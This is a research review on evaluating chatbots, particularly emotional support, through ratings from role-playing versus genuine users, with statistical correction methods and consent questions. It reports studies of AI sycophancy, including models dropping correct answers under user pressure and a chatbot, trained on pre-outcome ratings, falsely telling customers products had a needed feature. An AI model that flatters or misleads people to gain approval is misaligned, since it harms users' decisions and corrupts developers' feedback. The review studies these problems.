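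In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy and with the quality of users' work. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" ones, which told it to put accuracy before agreement, to strongly sycophantic ones. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

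In a study of 200 people who discussed policies such as a four-day working week, the objective version of the AI model received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Another 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. A language model rated their final emails about equally good whichever version they had used.

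Naveed and Fain's participants gave the strongly sycophantic version high marks, although it abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure and its users wrote no better emails. This is a reason not to use approval as a measure of quality, but it does not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The study measured accuracy on test questions, approval in discussions of opinion, and writing quality in a third task with different people. Its instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked a brusque manner rather than the disagreement itself. The email writers were also role-playing, with assigned complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours.

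### Who leaves a rating, and who says nothing

All of these studies either asked everyone for a judgment or used ratings that people chose to give. Most users of a real product never rate anything, because rating takes effort and does little to help with their task. In a sample of 40,000 chat sessions, *UXBench* (2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 signs of a repeated request and 4,773 of a rephrased one. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, notes that the effort of giving feedback biases it towards more expressive people.

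Genuine users express more negative than positive opinions in some channels and the reverse in others, so no single correction would suit both. Shi and colleagues, who built WildFeedback, found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that programmers' messages to a coding assistant were extremely negative about seven times as often as they were extremely positive, though both were rare. But *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes for an AI tool that comments on research papers.

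Even a click can be ambiguous. Users of the reviewing tool marked as resolved 24% of the comments they had upvoted and 41% of those they had downvoted. Presumably some had fixed the problem, while others were dismissing a comment they disagreed with.

Silence is even harder to interpret. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that over 95% of users in data on video recommendations reported at most 1% of the videos they saw, and suggests that many skip what they dislike. The record would look the same whether the bereaved woman put down her phone because a reply helped her fall asleep or because it was useless.

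Selective feedback can even reverse the ranking of two replies. In an invented example, 1,000 people receive a reply that agrees with them and another 1,000 receive one that questions them. Those who like the agreeing reply are delighted, while those who like the questioning reply are quietly satisfied.

| | Agreeing reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who like it | 600 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 30 (5% of them) | 7 (1% of them) |
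| People who dislike it | 400 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down ratings | 8 (2% of them) | 6 (2% of them) |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 79% | 54% |

Genuine users choose whether to rate a reply, so their ratings can misrepresent what most users prefer. Even if more users like a reply that questions them, a reply that agrees with them can get much better ratings if the people who like it are more likely to rate. Paid workers who must choose between the two replies may misjudge them, but the developer at least gets an answer from every worker.

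### Feedback inside the conversation

A user's next message reveals more than a button click because a complaint can explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare AI models. They found many complaints, especially later in conversations, and little praise.

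Praise also meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average, which suggests that users were thanking the model for good work on a demanding task. In LMSYS, they were of the lowest quality, and many came from people who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. These were genuine users who meant their approval, but a developer who rewarded every praised reply would reward some of the replies it most wanted to prevent.

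Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took replies that users had complained about and had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the complaint. They trained two small models on each set of new replies. On 80 short questions written for testing, including the complaint raised the score in three of four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. On WildBench's longer and harder questions, including the complaint lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

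The researchers suggest that WildBench's questions already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the stated request less closely. Some of the noise may also come from GPT-4o-mini, which identified the feedback. In conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, it correctly judged whether the user was praising, complaining or doing neither only 55% of the time.

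### Ratings before and after the consequences

Enacted and genuine users usually share one limitation, which is that they rate a reply before they know how its advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives the AI a reason to mislead them:

1. A user's rating depends partly on how well the user expects things to go.
2. The AI's reply influences that expectation.
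3. Training on these ratings therefore rewards replies that raise expectations, whether or not they are true.
4. If the rater first sees an outcome that does not depend on the AI's claims, exaggeration stops paying.

In one experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose between three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A language model played the customer, decided what to buy and judged the service. Training the chatbot on judgments made before the customer learned the outcome raised its satisfaction ratings but lowered the real value of the purchases. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K screen the customer needed, although none did. A chatbot trained on judgments made after the customer learned the outcome admitted that no product had one.

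Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave them a requirement, such as an 8K screen. Participants talked to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

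| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them alone would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The participants were enacted users, since the researchers gave them their requirements and they would not receive a television. The result is encouraging for role-play because enacted users who learned of a bad outcome changed their ratings even though it didn't affect them. But real buyers who ended up with the wrong television might change their ratings more, and the study included none for comparison.

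The training also relied on simulated consequences, because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad advice may be unethical. The argument is that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to lie, as long as the chatbot's claims cannot influence it. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward the wrong advice. In the shop, a table of product features shows whether a television has an 8K screen, but nobody has a table showing whether the bereaved woman's sister would pick up the phone. If the simulation assumes that families usually reconcile, the chatbot will learn to recommend calling, even to people whose relatives are cruel. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with longer and more complicated consequences will need other forms of simulation.

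### The case for detached judges

Given these faults in genuine feedback, a developer might prefer to rely on paid judges who don't have the need behind the request. A judge who isn't part of the user's quarrel gains nothing when a reply takes the user's side. The developer can also tell judges what sycophancy looks like and give them the facts needed to check a claim. Several judges can compare two systems on the same messages, but genuine users each bring their own request, so their feedback mixes differences between users with differences between replies.

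The GPT-4o episode supports this case, since expert testers had doubts about a model that users liked. So does the fact that real patients rated doctors generously even when interviews showed that the doctors had disappointed them. But the expert testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone. Playing a part doesn't guarantee detachment either, since people who only imagined a quarrel also rewarded agreement. The advantage therefore applies mainly to judges whom the developer asks to assess a reply, and much less to workers asked to react as the user would.

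Detachment also has a drawback, because someone without the need may not know what it is. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. The reward model preferred the reply informed by the complaint 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. The replies were the same both times, so the increase came entirely from the added information about the user's wishes.

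Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this explains why user feedback has looked so unhelpful. They planted errors in good replies, for example by changing a database command to delete every account instead of only inactive ones. They had two AI models repair the replies, with and without simulated feedback about the error. Feedback raised the stronger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the weaker model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

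The researchers then took the cases where only the repair made with feedback had worked, and had a language model compare the two repairs. It preferred the working one in 81% of cases for the weaker model, but in only 55% for the stronger one. With real users' feedback, the figures were 54% and 34%. The results for real feedback are less certain, because the automated check of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators. Human judges might also do better than language models. Still, the judge did worst where the stronger model had needed the user's help, which is where the user's knowledge was most valuable.

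Before the test with real users, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the feedback because it would not apply to everyone who made the same request. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Removing such feedback makes sense for improving a general recipe, but emotional support consists largely of such details. A briefed judge who reads the bereaved woman's message about clearing the flat may well prefer the reply that suggests taking a friend. If she then writes that her mum was the only person she could have asked, the judge learns something no briefing could have included.

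## Combining enacted and genuine feedback

Before combining feedback from enacted and genuine users, a developer has to find out how much the two groups' judgments differ and in which conversations.

### Two judges for the same transcript

To measure the judgment gap alone, a developer can ask genuine users to choose between two replies during their own conversations, then show enacted users the same conversations and replies and ask them the same question. The developer needs permission to show users' conversations to strangers, and needs several enacted users to judge each conversation to measure how much they disagree among themselves.

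Medical researchers have done much the same with filmed consultations and "analogue patients", people who watch a recording and imagine being the patient. In *Can naive viewers put themselves in the patients' shoes?* (Blanch-Hartigan, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 216 analogue patients rated their satisfaction with 46 recorded consultations. The average rating of four analogue patients had a reliability of 0.70, which implies that the ratings of any two would correlate at about 0.37, close to the 0.40 among actors in Rochester. The analogue patients' ratings correlated with the real patients' ratings at only 0.29.

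That correlation rose to 0.65 among patients who were less than perfectly satisfied, and the researchers conclude that the method is valid. Judging by the reported p-value, that group had only about 20 patients, so the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.85. Still, full marks from contented patients probably do hide some agreement, and a forced choice between two replies mostly avoids this problem.

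*The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (Van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 34 studies and found that analogue patients gave an average rating of 54 out of 100, compared with about 80 for real patients in an earlier meta-analysis. The review concludes that the two groups' views largely overlap, but only two of the 34 studies compared analogue patients with the patients in the recordings, and one of those found no relation. That study used student raters and elderly patients, which may explain the result, so a developer should match raters to users at least by age.

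Agreement also depends on the question. In *Substance over Style* (2025), 31 people each held five conversations with coaching chatbots, and three experts then rated the 155 transcripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between users and experts was 0.52 for usability and 0.48 for goal-setting, but 0.25 for questions about how the chatbot had explored the user's motivation. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that outside raters were moderately reliable on usefulness and much less so on rapport. Many of the raters' separate ratings also followed a single overall impression. Asking enacted users separately about tone may therefore be less informative than it seems, because their answers may only repeat whether they liked the reply.

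Reading a transcript is also different from playing the user. In *Perspective matters*, standardized patients gave medical students higher marks on nearly every item when judging from an outside perspective than when judging as the patient. A developer whose workers normally hold live conversations should therefore have them type the genuine user's messages and receive the replies one at a time. Selection bias is harder to fix. When Burt and colleagues asked 741 patients for permission to film their consultations, 212 did not take part, and those who gave a reason often mentioned the nature of their medical problem. The judgment gap may be largest in the conversations that people refuse to share.

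### Separate conversations with the same system

Alternatively, role-players and genuine users can have their own conversations with the same version of a system and answer the same rating question, so nobody has to read a stranger's messages. The difference between their ratings is the total gap, which combines differences in input and judgment. However, the groups also differ in pay, in familiarity with the system and in who chooses to answer, so the developer should invite a random sample of genuine users to rate and count how many decline.

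The comparison becomes more useful if the developer randomly gives each person one of two versions. Any constant difference in generosity between the two groups then cancels out, and the developer can see whether both groups favour the same version.

A developer can also combine the two designs to calculate the input gap, which is the total gap minus the judgment gap measured on genuine users' conversations.

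### People and their simulated counterparts

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons with simulated users. They invited 530 participants in the PRISM dataset back after two years. Participants held four conversations, including one about their own emotional wellbeing. In each, they talked to four unlabelled language models side by side and then ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile of their background, values and wishes for AI. In one condition it ranked the participant's own transcripts, and in the other it held new conversations under the same instructions and ranked those.

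| Agreement with the participant's ranking | Simulated user, participant's transcripts | Simulated user, new conversations | The participant's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite among four models | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The last column shows how well people's rankings matched the scores they gave in the same session, which is a sensible upper limit on how well any stand-in could match them. A tau of 0.11 means the simulated user ordered only about 56% of pairs the same way the person did. Yet across all participants, the simulated and human results for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher.

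The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on only four models and because people and simulated users both preferred longer replies, which the winning models tended to write. In new conversations, simulated users also ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model best 7.2% of the time. Because Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, this bias averaged out in the overall result, but it still made individual rankings unreliable. That is tolerable for a developer choosing between four finished systems, but not for one training on the individual choices.

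Simulated users' conversations were far more alike than people's, especially on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. Giving the simulated user the person's real opening message did not help much. GPT-4o is an old model and better simulation methods exist, so these figures are not a limit on what simulated users can do.

Another result is encouraging for the use of stand-ins of any kind. Training a model on the pooled PRISM ratings raised participants' scores for it by 4.3 points out of 100, and tailoring it to each person's own earlier ratings added only 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from other people's preferences. However, those people had rated replies to their own messages, and the training also made the models more sycophantic, which participants rewarded.

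### Random assignment to a real or a borrowed problem

Comparing genuine users with paid workers also compares different kinds of people. To remove that difference, researchers could recruit only people with a current problem, then randomly assign half to discuss it and half to role-play a case written from another participant's account. Both groups would then cover the same problems. This design would compare real and imagined problems directly, which Cheng and colleagues' separate experiments on quarrels did not.

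If 50% of role-players and 60% of genuine users prefer the reassuring reply, or the reverse, a study needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study also needs each person to rate two conversations, their own and one from the other group, to separate differences in how the groups judge from differences in their conversations.

A grieving woman who plays a man in debt is still grieving, so her judgments may be closer to a genuine user's than a calm worker's would be. The experiment would then understate the gap between genuine users and the calm workers a developer might hire. People may also drop out when they learn they can't talk about their own problem. If the most distressed leave the role-play group but stay in the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

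### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Once a developer has some conversations that both kinds of user have rated, those ratings can correct a much larger set that only enacted users have rated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists with many cheap machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For an average, it is a long-established technique from survey sampling, and it works just as well when the cheap ratings come from people:

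corrected mean = enacted mean in the large sample + average of (genuine − enacted) in the paired sample

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected mean plus or minus

1.96 × √(d² / n + e² / N)

where d is the standard deviation of the differences in the n paired conversations, and e is the standard deviation of the enacted ratings in the N others.

Suppose enacted users rate 2,000 genuine users' conversations for how understood the user would feel, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their mean is 5.6 and their standard deviation 1.2. In another 200 conversations, drawn at random from the same pool, the genuine users gave ratings too, and these were 0.7 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the differences. The corrected mean is 5.6 − 0.7 = 4.9, and the margin is

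1.96 × √(1.0² / 200 + 1.2² / 2,000) = 0.15

so the interval runs from 4.75 to 5.05. Without the correction, the developer would have reported 5.55 to 5.65, which is narrower and wrong.

The 200 genuine ratings alone would also have given an unbiased estimate. If their standard deviation is 1.3, their margin is 0.18, so adding the 2,000 enacted ratings reduced the margin only to 0.15, about as much as 95 more genuine ratings would have. This also assumes that enacted and genuine ratings correlate at 0.68. At the 0.29 that Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues found, the combined margin would be 0.21, and the developer would do better to ignore the enacted data.

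*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by choosing how much weight to give the enacted ratings, so that poor ones do almost no harm. With a correlation of 0.29 and the best weight, the 2,000 enacted ratings are worth about 17 genuine ones. A developer can therefore run a small paired study first to work out whether more enacted ratings are worth buying.

The formula corrects only the judgment gap. It requires genuine users to have written all the conversations, because an invented conversation has no genuine user to rate it. It also corrects an average rather than individual choices, so it helps evaluate a system but does not repair the data used to train a reward model.

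### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that enacted users make the same errors in the large sample as in the paired one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states this assumption for language models that act as judges, and it applies equally to people. The assumption fails if people in crisis never rate their conversations.

Suppose genuine ratings are 0.5 points lower than enacted ones in ordinary conversations and 2.5 points lower in the 10% that involve a crisis. The average difference is then 0.7, as above. If the paired sample includes no crisis conversations, the developer finds a difference of only 0.5 and reports a mean of 5.1. With the same margin, the interval runs from 4.95 to 5.25 and excludes the true value of 4.9. The corrected rating for crisis conversations is two points too high.

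If some people in crisis agree to give ratings, the developer can invite more of them, calculate a separate correction for crises, and weight the crisis and ordinary results by how common each kind of conversation is. If none agree, the developer has no basis for a crisis correction and should report a result for ordinary conversations only.

A change to the system can also invalidate the correction, even if users keep sending the same messages. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a new version may write in a different style, which changes the judge's bias. For example, a correction learned from a blunt chatbot may not suit a flattering one, because enacted and genuine users may differ more in how they rate flattery. Researchers can check for this by collecting a few genuine ratings of the new version and testing whether the corrected ratings are right on average.

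### Improving the enactment

Better role-play could shrink the gaps before any correction, but the evidence for most improvements concerns realism or consistency, not agreement with genuine users.

A fuller brief gives the enacted user a history, a reason for writing now, and something they would rather not mention. Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) go further in *Conversation Analysis Based Simulation (CABS)* and base the acting on patterns observed in recordings of real consultations. This should bring what enacted users say closer to what genuine users say, since an actor can copy how patients delay or deflect. There is less reason to expect it to improve enacted users' judgments, since a more vivid scenario did not improve predictions in the experiment on a racist remark.

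Detailed instructions and checks keep the role-play consistent. *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty*, a Dutch study, gave its actor detailed instructions on the patient's background, behaviour and questions. An AI developer could give workers similar instructions and reject conversations in which the worker forgets the case or agrees to everything. These checks test only the worker's acting, not how the worker judges replies.

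The medical evidence shows little difference between ratings from people with and without lived experience of an illness. In two cancer studies that van Vliet and colleagues reviewed, women who had been treated for breast cancer judged filmed consultations much as women without that history did. *Video-based communication assessment for weight management counseling training in medical residents* cites a similar result for cancer and obesity, where ratings from people with and without the condition correlated highly. Healthy people may imagine illness well, or survivors, who are no longer waiting for a diagnosis, may judge like other calm people. Distinguishing these explanations would require ratings from women who were hearing the news at that moment. *All eyes on the patient*, a study of trust in cancer doctors, recruited both groups because it was unclear whose ratings were more valid.

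Participants can also bring a mild problem of their own, which gives them real facts, real motives and some stake in the answer. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) collected 200 conversations from 11 people, who spoke as themselves on randomly assigned topics such as money or friends. After each conversation, they went back over every turn, recorded what they had felt, and compared the model's reply with a revised one and with their own ideal version. The best of 11 language models predicted their preferences in 64.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models ranked the replies slightly worse than chance. Participants had written one of the three replies themselves, so some of the preferences that models failed to predict must have been easy for participants to state.

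This approach is probably the best improvement for everyday emotional support, but it still leaves out people who don't want to discuss their problems for a study. In *SENSE-7*, Suh and colleagues found that participants who chose personal topics tended to have higher trait empathy and more interest in using AI daily. The approach also gives no guidance on severe distress, where ratings from role-played and genuine users may differ more. A developer could test this by having both groups rate conversations of increasing severity, up to the point where nobody will share their own, and checking whether the difference grows.

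### Asking people in distress

All of this requires feedback from some people who are having a bad time, and a person in crisis can't easily weigh a consent form. A developer can ask when users set up an account, but users can't foresee then what they will write. Asking a few days after a conversation lets people decide about actual messages, though it misses those who never come back. Asking at both times is probably the most defensible arrangement, with refusal as the default and the choice having no effect on the help a person receives. People should also be able to withdraw, and the developer should tell them the date after which their ratings will already have influenced a trained model.

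Lubrano and colleagues told participants that the model was not a therapy tool, let them change a distressing topic, and encouraged them to leave out or alter identifying details. Those safeguards suit a planned study, but a genuine user writing at three in the morning has no project lead to contact, so a product that collects ratings from such users needs to include a way to reach a person.

Collecting donated transcripts interrupts no one, since the conversations are already over. For the transcripts replayed in DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board. Software replaced names and other identifiers, and eight researchers then looked for what it had missed. They could not do this reliably for very long conversations, so they did not release those conversations. That was the right decision, but it leaves other researchers without the long histories in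 which models behaved worst. Controlled access, in which approved researchers work with the data on a secure system, may be better than publication.

Removing names does not fully protect other people mentioned in the conversation. The bereaved woman can consent to share her account of her mother's flat, but her sister has not agreed to let strangers read that she came to the hospital twice in two months, and anyone in the family would recognize the story.

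Experiments can also withhold better care. In van Vliet and colleagues' paper, some researchers explain that they used filmed consultations because they could not ethically assign real patients to a doctor who communicated badly. A developer can fairly assign distressed users at random between two replies if informed people disagree about which is better, such as one that asks about the sister and one that begins with the deadline. If clinicians already consider one reply unsafe, the comparison should use enacted users. Showing a distressed person both replies and asking her to choose is worse still, because she reads the bad one whichever she picks. It is kinder to show her one reply and ask about it later.

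Participants assigned to role-play someone else's problem also came with a problem of their own, so researchers should offer them the same help afterwards. Researchers should also set payment carefully, because a generous fee for having a current crisis encourages people to invent one, and the researchers would then mistake role-played feedback for genuine feedback.

### Which evidence for which question

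Das and colleagues recommend combining standardized patients with observation of real ones, because the two methods suit different questions. AI developers can likewise use role-played and genuine users for different questions, and rely on clinicians and later follow-up to assess what user ratings can't measure.

| Question | Most suitable evidence | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system follow a crisis protocol? | Enacted or replayed messages, with clinicians judging the replies | Compare the messages with how genuine users disclose a crisis |
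| Is the reply clear and easy to follow? | Enacted users | Have genuine users rate a small sample |
| What do users ask, and when do they reject advice or leave? | Genuine conversations, with consent | Find out who refused to share theirs |
| Does the user feel understood? | Genuine users' ratings of their own conversations | Invite a random sample, and add enacted ratings only if the two correlate well |
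| Is the user better off later? | Follow-up of genuine users, randomly assigned between replies that nobody has good reason to think worse | Use evidence besides the user's opinion, such as sleep or contact with other people |
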